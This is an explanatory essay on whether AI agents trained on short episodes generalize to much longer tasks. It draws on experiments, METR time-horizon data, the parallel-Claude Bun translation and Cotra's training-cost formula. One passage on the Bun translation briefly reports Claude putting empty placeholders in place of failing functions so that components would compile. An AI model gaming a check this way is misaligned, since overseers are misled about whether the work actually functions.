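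Using half of the long demonstrations worked about as well as using all of them and cut the total time by 23% compared with using a 16K limit throughout. Which half the model saw made almost no difference. Selection mattered more in some other settings, such as a 12K limit with a quarter of the demonstrations, where the most predictable ones led to 125 successes and random ones to 116. At 16K, the main benefit came from learning short openings before adding long material.

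Some of that benefit may come from extra training. The two-stage models went through the chosen demonstrations two more times, and Dang and colleagues did not test a model that spent the same extra time on 8K openings. Even so, adding more of the long demonstrations helped less and less. The first quarter added 14 successes, the second quarter about 10, and the remaining half about 2.

### Tasks that don't fit in the context window

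A demonstration of 16K tokens is short compared with the task records in *KLong*. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of machine learning papers, which can take an agent more than 12 hours. The record of such an attempt is too long for the model's context window, so the model can't learn from it in one piece.

Liu and colleagues split Claude Sonnet 4.5's demonstrations into overlapping pieces that each fit in the context window and together cover the whole job. Each piece begins with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by one stretch of the later work. After this training, the model's attempts grew from 115 turns to 733 on average, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Its score on PaperBench, which grades reproductions of 20 papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. The earlier version had not been trained on these demonstrations,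 so the gain reflects both longer examples and practice at this kind of task.

KLong was then trained with reinforcement learning under a time limit that rose from 2 hours to 4 and then 6. A judge model graded the code against a detailed checklist, so an unfinished reproduction could earn partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, nearly every 2-hour attempt would have earned nothing. The PaperBench score rose to 57.3 after the 2-hour stage, 58.7 after the 4-hour stage and 62.6 after the 6-hour stage.

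Unlike the terminal agents, this model showed no sign of leveling off, and it gained most at the longest time limit. But each stage also added training, and Liu and colleagues report no run that kept the limit at 2 hours or started it at 6, so it is unclear how much the longer episodes contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the model already worked for almost 9 hours per attempt. Training on episodes of at most 6 hours therefore improved its performance on a job that usually takes longer, which is some evidence of transfer.

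Reinforcement learning on papers carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. The model fixed 314 of 500 software issues, up from 304. It solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

### Why the plateau depends on the tasks

In all of these experiments, agents with some longer experience outperformed those that had only the shortest episodes. The point at which more length stopped helping ranged from 20 turns to somewhere beyond 6 hours. Zhang and colleagues' data suggest a simple reason, because they recorded how long successful attempts took halfway through training:

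| Benchmark | Median success | 90% of successes finished within | Plateau began at |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 11 turns | 24 turns | 20 turns |
| AppWorld | 14 turns | 37 turns | 30 turns |

On both benchmarks, raising the turn limit stopped helping at about the point where most successful attempts could finish within it. Beyond that, the extra turns went mainly to attempts that still failed. Tai and colleagues likewise found that incorrect attempts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every step of training.

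If this explanation is right, performance would plateau later on a benchmark with longer tasks. Results on the terminal tasks support this. Cracking an archive's password took successful agents about 30 rounds of commands. The 4K and 8K models never succeeded, while the 12K model succeeded in 4 of 8 attempts and the 16K model in 5. On a benchmark of such tasks, 16K tokens might have been worth the extra hours.

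The plateau at 30 turns was found on errands that take 14 turns, so it doesn't imply that 30-turn episodes would prepare an agent for a 3,000-turn job. The share of episodes that must be long may predict training cost better than the maximum episode length does. Dang and colleagues' model needed only about half of the long demonstrations, but they measured this at a single length. In the crafting game that Men and colleagues studied, the longest tasks required a larger share of long examples than the medium ones. None of the agent experiments measured how that share changes as tasks grow from dozens of actions to thousands.

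## What the long tasks of current frontier agents show

Most controlled experiments on agents stop at a few dozen actions, but agents built on the strongest current models already work through thousands. This suggests an argument for transfer without a controlled experiment: frontier agents finish tasks that take people hours or days, and their developers can't have trained them on many episodes of that length, so short training must generalize.

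The argument's first premise is about how many hours a task takes a human, while its second is about the length of the agent's own episodes, which can be much shorter.

### How long the tasks are

The usual evidence for the first premise is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

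P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published newer results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

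The intervals are wide because long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the length of the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was therefore longer than any task in the test. In May, METR began warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and it has since added longer ones.

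ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The argument for transfer doesn't depend on precise figures, since even 5.3 hours is a long task. An agent with a 50% success rate can still finish some hours-long tasks reliably. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. There is less evidence about tasks that take several days.

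The evidence also comes mostly from self-contained tasks that a program can score, such as METR's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from inside two developers. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from a general capability index instead of using METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

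A program can check the results of METR's tasks, as training with outcome rewards also requires, so these tasks may differ from training tasks mainly in length. That would make them a useful test of whether training on short tasks transfers to longer ones. But success on them is little evidence of how well agents do long work that nobody can score automatically.

### The same work in the agent's own units

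METR estimates that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because agents take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. If an agent is four times as fast, a task that takes a person 12 hours is a 3-hour episode for the agent.

A task's difficulty for an AI doesn't rise evenly with the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated this relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model trained on one-hour tasks succeeds on ten-hour ones, the longer tasks are not necessarily ten times as difficult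 for it.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun from Zig to Rust. At 2,000 working hours each, that is 6,000 hours.

| | Whole translation | Per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 15,840 minutes (11 days) | 2.6 minutes |
| Tokens written | 690 million | 115,000 |
| Tokens read | about 78 billion | 13 million |

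The speed came from running many copies of Claude at once. If all 64 copies had worked throughout, they would have spent a total of about 16,900 hours, nearly three times the estimated human time. On that assumption, a single copy was slower than an engineer, partly because about half of the copies were reviewing work instead of producing it.

These rates apply to one project and depend on one person's estimate of the human time. Bai and colleagues found only a weak relationship between human time and token use, so other projects could have very different rates.

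### Could developers train on episodes this long?

The second premise is largely a claim about cost. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* test, Claude Opus 4.7 did weeks of human work in a single 14-hour run that cost $251. At that price, eight attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks would cost about $2 million, which is little relative to a leading developer's budget. The same number of attempts at projects the size of the Bun translation, at $165,000 per attempt, would cost $1.3 billion.

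Calendar time is a tighter limit. If each update to the model had to wait for a fresh batch of 14-hour episodes, 100 updates would take 58 days, and with 11-day episodes they would take three years. Asynchronous training would shorten both times.

*KLong*, the model that reproduces machine learning papers, has already been trained on episodes of several hours, with a time limit that rose to 6 hours. Some of that time presumably went to waiting for experiments to run, so the model may have worked for less time than the episodes lasted. Still, if agents are several times faster than people, a 6-hour episode can cover a task that takes a person more than a day.

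The second premise therefore fails for the range in which METR's measurements are most reliable, because developers could have trained on many episodes of that length. It is plausible for projects that take people months, but the evidence for the first premise in that range comes from a few individual projects.

### What developers have disclosed

The clearest figures come from models whose developers published their methods. They measure different things:

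| Model | Disclosed length | What the figure limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 65,536 tokens | one reasoning attempt in reinforcement learning |
| MiniMax-M1 | 80,000 tokens | one reasoning attempt in reinforcement learning |
| KLong | 6 hours | one agent attempt in reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | 200,000 tokens | the text the model could attend to at once, in training before reinforcement learning |

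*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained its 744-billion-parameter model of the same name. The model first learned from general text. During mid-training, it continued to predict text, with a focus on long records of agents at work, while its context grew from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning came later, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and finally on general tasks.

The 200,000-token figure therefore doesn't show how many actions an agent took in a reinforcement learning episode. A model can also gain experience with long sequences by learning from finished records, which takes far less compute than producing long rollouts. While adapting GLM-5 to a form of attention that needs less compute, Z.ai ran 1,000 training steps, each with 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens. That comes to about 2.8 billion tokens, four times as many as Claude wrote during the entire Bun translation.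 So GLM-5 trained on many long sequences, even if its reinforcement learning episodes were short.

Much less is public about the leading closed models. METR's page on time horizons gives no training lengths for the models it ranks, and Sumner gives none for the pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 that did much of the translation. Neither account therefore has enough information to calculate the ratio of test length to training length.

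Commercial secrecy is a likely reason that developers don't disclose training lengths. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Training lengths could well fall under the same policy, since they would help a competitor plan its own training.

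### Compaction and the software around the model

An agent can also finish a task much longer than any stretch of text it has handled, because other software manages its history. Chen and colleagues call this software the harness. It runs the loop of actions, stores information, retries failed steps and may start further agents. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. They list measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute among the field's unresolved problems.

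Compaction is the harness function most relevant to task length. When the history approaches the limit of the context window, the model writes a summary of the work so far. The harness then removes the old history, and the model continues from the summary and whatever files it has saved. Reasoning Cache does much the same for a chain of thought.

Suppose an agent has a 200,000-token context window and reduces its history to 10,000 tokens each time the window fills. Each stretch of work after the first then has room for 190,000 new tokens, so a task that generates 2 million tokens takes 11 stretches and 10 compactions. No stretch is longer than the context window. But the agent still needs skills it doesn't learn from a single stretch, such as writing summaries that keep what later work will need and noticing when a conclusion carried over from an earlier stretch is wrong.

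Developers can directly train a model to work across several context windows. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had trained its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this using compaction. If training episodes include one or two compactions and the agent later works through ten, some transfer is taking place, but only from a few compactions to many.

METR's tasks are hard to split among parallel copies of an agent. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A harness can divide such a task into successive stretches but can't easily give the parts to agents that share no information. METR's agents also work without human guidance, so human supervision can't explain their results.

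### How the Bun translation divided a year of work

The Bun translation combined parallel copies of Claude, automatic checks and human supervision. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Claude then went through the program's data structures to work out how long each piece of memory had to remain valid, and recorded the results in a table. Every later copy could use these two files without needing the earlier discussion in its context.

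After a trial on three files, the workflows translated all 1,448 files, which averaged about 370 lines each. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

None of the translated code worked at first, and the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors in it. A workflow sorted the errors by component and file and divided them among the copies, which fixed them in 1,610 commits. Later workflows got the program's commands running and then fixed failing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

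By a rough calculation, the pieces were small. The project used about 106,000 written tokens per commit. If four copies shared the work equally, each wrote about 27,000 tokens, less than half of R1-Zero's final token limit. Each would have read about 3 million tokens, enough for 50 actions with an average history of 60,000 tokens. The actual pieces must have varied widely in size, since some commits added tens of thousands of lines and others only a few.

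The checks mattered as much as the size of the pieces. If each of the 6,502 commits had a 99% chance of being correct and nobody checked them, the chance of a correct program under the p^n baseline would be practically zero. In the actual project, the compiler, the reviewers and more than a million test assertions gave the copies repeated chances to find and fix mistakes. Even so, 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and broke after it) got through, and the team has since fixed them.

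Sumner also corrected problems that the copies did not solve themselves. About two minutes into the full translation, copies that shared a code repository began to undo one another's work, so Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the goal was to make every component compile, Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that contained errors, and Sumner gave the reviewers a stricter rule. Without these changes, the copies could have repeated the same mistake across hundreds of files.

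For most of the 11 days, then, someone was watching for errors that affected the whole project, and no single copy of Claude had to keep track of a plan from the first day to the last. Claude contributed to the planning by writing the workflows and working out how to untangle components that depended on one another, but Sumner chose the order of the stages and judged when each was going wrong.

The task was also unusually easy to divide. The old program specified what the new one had to do, and the existing tests could check both. A team designing a new program would have to work out many of its requirements along the way. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, attributes the result to one engineer closely monitoring Claude, and says Claude would probably have done "a terrible job" if someone had simply asked it to rewrite the program without mistakes.

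### Which disclosure would be decisive

METR's results are better evidence of transfer than the Bun translation, because the agents work unattended on tasks that don't split into independent parts. The results show that a model and its harness can together finish some tasks that take people many hours. But the lengths of the model's training episodes are unknown, so the results can't show that these tasks were longer.

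A developer could settle this by publishing the lengths of a model's reinforcement learning episodes in both actions and tokens, counted across any compactions. The length limit alone would not be enough, since most attempts end well before it. The developer would also have to report the model's success on tasks that require more actions than its longest training episodes, with the same harness and no human help.

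If a model trained only on episodes of up to 300 actions completed 3,000-action tasks as often as its per-step accuracy predicted, that would be strong evidence of horizon generalization over a tenfold range. Training a second copy on the longer tasks would then show how much the shorter training had lowered the success rate. If thousands of the original model's training episodes had already reached 3,000 actions, the same success would be evidence only that long training works.

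Developers already have most of these records. If they consider the details too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic could publish only the ratio of the longest tasks a model completes to the longest episodes in its training. This ratio would reveal much less about the training method than the full records.

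## What short-to-long transfer does to horizon-scaled training costs

Because developers rarely publish the lengths of their training episodes, forecasters have to make assumptions about how training compute depends on task length. In the biological anchors forecast, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model helped. If skills learned in short episodes carry over to long tasks, the effective horizon can be much shorter than the tasks.

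### The cost formula

Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model as

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, with a central estimate of 10^16, about ten times Cotra's figure for the human brain. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, with a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14. The part in brackets is the number of data points the model needs. K and α describe how that number grows with model size, and α is about 0.8.

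In a smaller example, Cotra considers a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, and assumes that each data point takes one subjective hour. If the model has 3 billion parameters and K is 1,700, it needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 65 billion data points. At 3,600 seconds each and 10^11 operations per second, training takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, which Cotra prices at $200 million. If each game took ten hours to learn instead of one, the formula would give $2 billion, because the number of data points depends only on the size of the model and each one would take ten times as many operations.

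### Three ranges and their weights

Cotra divides the plausible values of H into three ranges:

| Range | Effective horizon length | Median length | Median training compute (operations) | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

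The compute figures are rounded, since under the formula each range takes exactly 1,000 times as much compute as the one before. Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but the one-year median is consistent with the starting point in Epoch AI's summary, one million seconds (1.7 weeks).

The other 35% went to estimates made on a different basis, such as the computation that evolution performed, and to the possibility that all the estimates are too low. One of these estimates, with a weight of 10%, takes its parameter count from the size of the human genome and also assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. This brings the total weight on long horizons to a quarter.

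These weights already allow for some transfer. Cotra started from the view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability might take a horizon of months or years. Cotra gave the medium range the most weight because she expected transfer from shorter tasks, human feedback and other shortcuts to reduce the horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If evidence shows modest transfer, reducing the 2020 estimate by the full amount would therefore count part of that transfer twice.

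In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved towards short horizons, mainly because of a lower bar for transformative AI. A model that automates most of the work of AI research could speed up progress enough to be transformative, and it might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. Cotra also gave "significant weight" to a new estimate with a horizon of about one subjective second, which corresponds to scaling up a language model and adding a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning.

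Cotra described these changes in words and did not give new percentages for the three ranges. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute note, but cheaper hardware and other revisions also contributed to the shift. Cotra did not base the update on new evidence of transfer, and had seen little sign in the previous two years that models could learn to learn efficiently with much less compute than the 2020 forecast assumed.

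### The argument, premise by premise

In its strictest form, the argument that cost grows with task length has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the most valuable tasks are long.
2. To learn a long task, a model has to train on episodes as long as the task.
3. The number of episodes it needs does not fall as they get longer.
4. Training cost therefore grows at least in proportion to task length.

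The conclusion follows if each step takes the same amount of compute. An agent's steps can take more compute as the history it rereads grows, unless compaction keeps that history short. Cotra doesn't make the argument this strictly, since the effective horizon may be shorter than the task, but the strict version is useful for seeing which assumptions the experiments test.

The experiments contradict the premise that training episodes must be as long as the task, though mostly for tasks not much longer than the episodes. The e3 models kept improving at twice their longest training budget, and Reasoning Cache worked at 32 times the length of a scored attempt, but both results came from longer thinking on problems of the same size. When tasks required more actions, Sudoku agents transferred to puzzles 1.5 times as long, while table-processing agents lost much of their accuracy at twice the training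 length. Agents often stopped benefiting from longer episodes at a point that depended on task length. Frontier agents complete much longer tasks, but the length of their training episodes is unknown.

There is less evidence on how many episodes a model needs, but some of it suggests that the number rises with task length. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, it rises in proportion to length. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, it rises exponentially without a curriculum and linearly with a well-paced one. In robot control, Park and colleagues found that even 1,000 times the usual amount of data was often not enough.

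Other results suggest that a model needs fewer long episodes once it has learned from short ones. Dang and colleagues' terminal agent performed as well with half of the long demonstrations as with all of them. But in Men and colleagues' crafting game, the longest tasks needed a larger share of their examples than medium ones did.

Few studies directly measure how the amount of training needed changes with task length. A comment in the forum discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points out that research on scaling reinforcement learning usually measures how performance on a game of a given length improves with more episodes. Such a study can't show how many episodes a longer version of the game would take.

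### A task 1,000 times as long

Suppose a developer trains an agent for 100-action tasks using 100-action episodes, and then wants one for 100,000-action tasks. The table shows how the training cost changes under different assumptions, with every action costing the same.

| Assumption | Episode length | Number of episodes | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | × 1,000 | unchanged | × 1,000 |
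| Agents can handle tasks ten times as long as their training episodes | × 100 | unchanged | × 100 |
| The number of episodes falls as the square root of their length | × 1,000 | ÷ 32 | × 32 |
| Both of these | × 100 | ÷ 10 | × 10 |
| The number of episodes rises in proportion to their length | × 1,000 | × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 |

Tenfold extrapolation cuts the cost of training by 90%, but the cost still grows in proportion to task length. A developer who can always train at a tenth of the task length needs 1,000-action episodes to reach 10,000-action tasks and 10,000-action episodes to reach 100,000-action tasks, which makes training ten times as expensive. The cost increase in the table is 100-fold rather than 1,000-fold only because the developer did not use extrapolation for the original agent. With extrapolation, 10-action episodes would have been enough for that agent, and the cost would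 have grown 1,000-fold.

On a log-log plot of training cost against task length, a fixed extrapolation ratio lowers the line without changing its slope. The slope falls only if the ratio grows with task length, or if the model needs fewer episodes as they get longer. With the square-root rule, the slope is one half, so making tasks 100 times as long raises the cost only tenfold.

The difference matters for forecasts because the compute that developers can afford also grows over time. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's projections have the price of computation halving every 2.5 years or so, algorithms doubling in efficiency every 2 to 3 years, and spending doubling every 2 years from 2025. Together these come to about 1.3 doublings a year, which gives the following waiting times:

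| Increase in task length | No transfer | Fixed tenfold extrapolation | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 7.7 years | 5.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 15.3 years | 12.8 years | 7.7 years |

Tenfold extrapolation shortens the wait by about 2.6 years in both rows, while the square-root rule halves it regardless of task length. The real waits should be shorter in all three columns. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later comparison with actual data found that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines spending, prices and better algorithms.

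### How quickly the need for long examples has to shrink

A developer can also train at several lengths. If 99% of episodes stay at 100 actions and 1% have 100,000, the total cost rises about 11-fold, compared with 1,000-fold if every episode had 100,000. The long episodes account for more than 90% of that cost, so making them ten times longer, while keeping them at 1% of episodes, would multiply the total by about nine again.

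Cotra has a simple model of a training mixture in which longer examples are rarer. The horizons increase tenfold at each step, from 1 second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). A fraction q of the data points have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next one, and so on. A high q means that the skills a model learns at one horizon leave it little to learn at the next.

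| q | Average horizon | Rise in cost when the longest horizon grows from 1.7 weeks to 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | about 500-fold |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | about 8-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | about 1.4-fold |

Cotra calculated the averages for q values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other figures follow from the same rule. When q is 0.8, each length has a fifth as many data points as the one before, but each point takes ten times as much compute, so the compute spent on each length doubles at each step. At 0.9, the number of data points falls tenfold at each step, so every length takes the same amount of compute. Above 0.9, most of the compute goes to the shortest examples, and the length of the longest task hardly affects the total.

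Training costs can therefore grow with task length even when transfer is strong. Cotra's model also assumes that q is the same at every length. If a model learned most of what it needed for day-long tasks from hour-long ones, but much less of what it needed for year-long tasks from month-long ones, training costs would start to rise steeply at longer lengths.

### Horizon and data in a toy task

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied how the amount of data a model needs grows with its size, using the strategy game Dota 2, a set of simpler video games called Procgen, and a toy task based on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The amount of data needed followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models. This supports the K × P^α part of Cotra's formula. The amount needed at a given model size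 varied greatly between environments, which the formula also allows.

In the toy task they varied the horizon, and found that the number of samples needed was the sum of two parts:

samples = a + b × h

Here h is the horizon, a is the fixed number of samples the task needs at any horizon, and b is the number of extra samples it needs for each step. Suppose a is 1 million and b is 1,000. The task then needs 1.01 million samples at a horizon of 10 steps and 2 million at 1,000 steps, so a 100-fold increase in the horizon only roughly doubles the number of samples. At 100,000 steps it needs 101 million, about 50 times as many as at 1,000.

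This makes the training requirement smaller than strict proportionality would suggest, especially at short horizons. But once b × h is much larger than a, the requirement grows in proportion to the horizon. The ratio of a to b determines whether that happens at an hour or a year for real tasks, and we can't get that ratio from a toy task.

Hilton and colleagues also define the horizon differently from Cotra. They mean the number of steps over which the training algorithm counts rewards. The developer sets this with a discount factor γ, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. By a common rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Cotra's effective horizon is a multiplier on how much experience training requires, and depends on the discount factor and everything else that makes a task hard to learn from.

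The two can differ from each other and from the length of the task. Cotra gives the example of OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which learned to play matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about 2 minutes. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre overall strategy. But the formula from the toy task leaves out reward sparsity, so an agent that gets one score at the end of a long project might need far more data than a + b × h, even with the same discount factor.

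### One bit per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that longer episodes yield less information for the same amount of compute, which is a reason to expect that the number of episodes won't fall as they get longer. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, whether the episode took 100 tokens or a million. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a paper on training methods for language models, likewise describes the outside information from each episode as not growing with the episode's length.

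In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one. Ord estimates that this provides at most 16 bits of information per token early in training and about 3 bits later. Reasoning models of early 2025 generated more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so reinforcement learning gave them less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents working on tasks that take people an hour or two, Ord guesses that an episode took about a million tokens, which means reinforcement learning provided on the order of a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

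One bit is the maximum, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average information in bits is

I = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Information per episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

Under the p^n baseline, an agent that completes half of its tasks at one length completes only about 0.1% of tasks ten times as long. If training moved straight to the longer tasks, each episode would take ten times as many actions and provide about a ninetieth as much information, so information per action would fall by a factor of about 900. A curriculum avoids most of that loss by keeping the success rate closer to 50%, but the longer episodes still reduce information per action tenfold. If learning a skill took a fixed number of bits, the number of training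 actions needed with a curriculum would grow in proportion to task length.

Ord lists several caveats to this argument. The figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more valuable than others. Whether a program works matters more to a programmer than the wording of a stranger's comment on a web page, even though pretraining may provide more information about the comment.

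A related reply is that a model may not need many bits. If pretraining has already taught it many ways to approach a problem, reinforcement learning may only have to make the good ones more likely. Picking one of 1,000 equally plausible strategies takes about 10 bits, while learning a strategy from scratch could take far more. If longer tasks mostly reuse strategies the model already has, it could have few bits left to learn even when the tasks are very long. This would explain how reinforcement learning has improved models so much with so little information. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth. If so, an agent might get much better at long software projects without getting better at long projects in general.

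Richer feedback could also raise the limit. A numerical score for partial success can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Written criticism can include what went wrong, as well as whether the attempt failed. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts for other models and gave it written critiques of earlier failures. With the critiques, training took less than half as many steps as with scores alone.

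Halving the number of steps is another one-time saving. Feedback would change the slope only if its amount grew with task length. If a program can check an agent's work every 100 actions, a 10,000-action episode gives 100 results instead of one, and the information per action no longer falls as tasks get longer. This works for a software project with separate tests for each part, but it is harder when nobody can tell until the end whether an early decision was good.

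Short tasks offer another way around the limit. The formula suggests that they provide more information per unit of compute than long tasks, although Ord warns that this approach could fail because a model already succeeds at most short tasks and so learns little from each one. Take an agent that completes half of its 1,000-action tasks. Under the p^n baseline, it completes 99.3% of 10-action tasks, each of which provides only about 0.06 bits. But 100 of these short tasks use as much compute as one long task and provide about 6 bits in total, compared with 1 bit from the long task. This advantage depends on transfer, because information from 10-action tasks is useless if the agent fails long tasks for reasons that never come up in short ones.

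In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute when it answers. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that a gain like the one between successive GPT models would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord connects this to reinforcement learning's low information yield.

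Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The lack of data is the more serious problem for Ord's estimate, because costs fall at every task length, which doesn't weaken the claim that longer tasks cost more. The estimate is also only indirect evidence about episode length, because it concerns total training compute, which developers can increase by running more episodes as well as longer ones.

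### Skills that may have no short version

All of these savings assume that short tasks contain most of what a model needs for long ones. Ord quotes the software developer and writer Steve Newman on training a model with month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..." But some of the skills may exist only in projects that long. For example, a manager might choose a contractor in the first week and discover in the fourth that the choice was a mistake. An agent trained only on one-day projects would never see the results of such a decision.

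An agent can practice much of project management within a few hours, including writing useful notes, tracking dependencies, and dropping a plan that has stopped working. It can also practice the fourth week of a project without working through the first three by starting from a saved record of them, much as Reasoning Cache starts training attempts from old summaries. But it then sees only the results of someone else's early decisions, so the reward for the fourth week doesn't improve its own choices in the first.

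Cotra suggests several ways to train early decisions more cheaply:

- **Stop the agent early.** The agent makes its decisions at the start, and the project then runs on without it until the result is known. This saves compute if the rest of the project is cheap to simulate. With a real project, the developer still has to wait a month for the result.
- **Reward good habits directly.** Adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before it makes any difference to their health. Experienced managers could likewise score an agent's first-week plan at once, but the agent then learns what they approve of, including their mistakes.
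- **Build long decisions out of short ones.** A model can combine many short steps of reasoning into a careful decision, and training can then teach it to reach the same decision directly. This needs steps that are reliable enough to combine.

The long-range part of a skill may also be simple, even if only long episodes can teach it. Cotra imagines a robot that has to learn both how to walk and that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Walking is complicated, but the robot gets feedback on it almost immediately. Learning which direction to walk takes very long episodes, but only a few of them. If training took a million one-step data points and 100 data points of 10,000 steps, the average data point would be about 2 steps long. Similarly, an agent might need only a few month-long projects to learn that it should check a contractor's references.

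Current agents' success on very long software tasks doesn't settle whether training on short tasks transfers to long ones, because many of those long tasks split into short ones. A comment on Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that this is the main reason for the success on the longest tasks, and predicts weaker results on work that would be hard to divide among many people who each know little about the whole. The essay's own forecast is similarly limited to software tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would complete half of such tasks that take people years or even decades. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon closer to hours or days.

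Cotra's main candidate for a skill that needs long episodes is learning a new field efficiently. A person might take months to master an unfamiliar branch of engineering, and the final weeks depend on what they learned in the first. To practice this, a model would repeatedly have to start on a subject it doesn't know and work at it for a long time. Even a small share of such training would be expensive. If 1% of data points lasted a subjective year and the rest were very short, the average horizon would be about 3.7 days, roughly 10,000 times the median of Cotra's short range.

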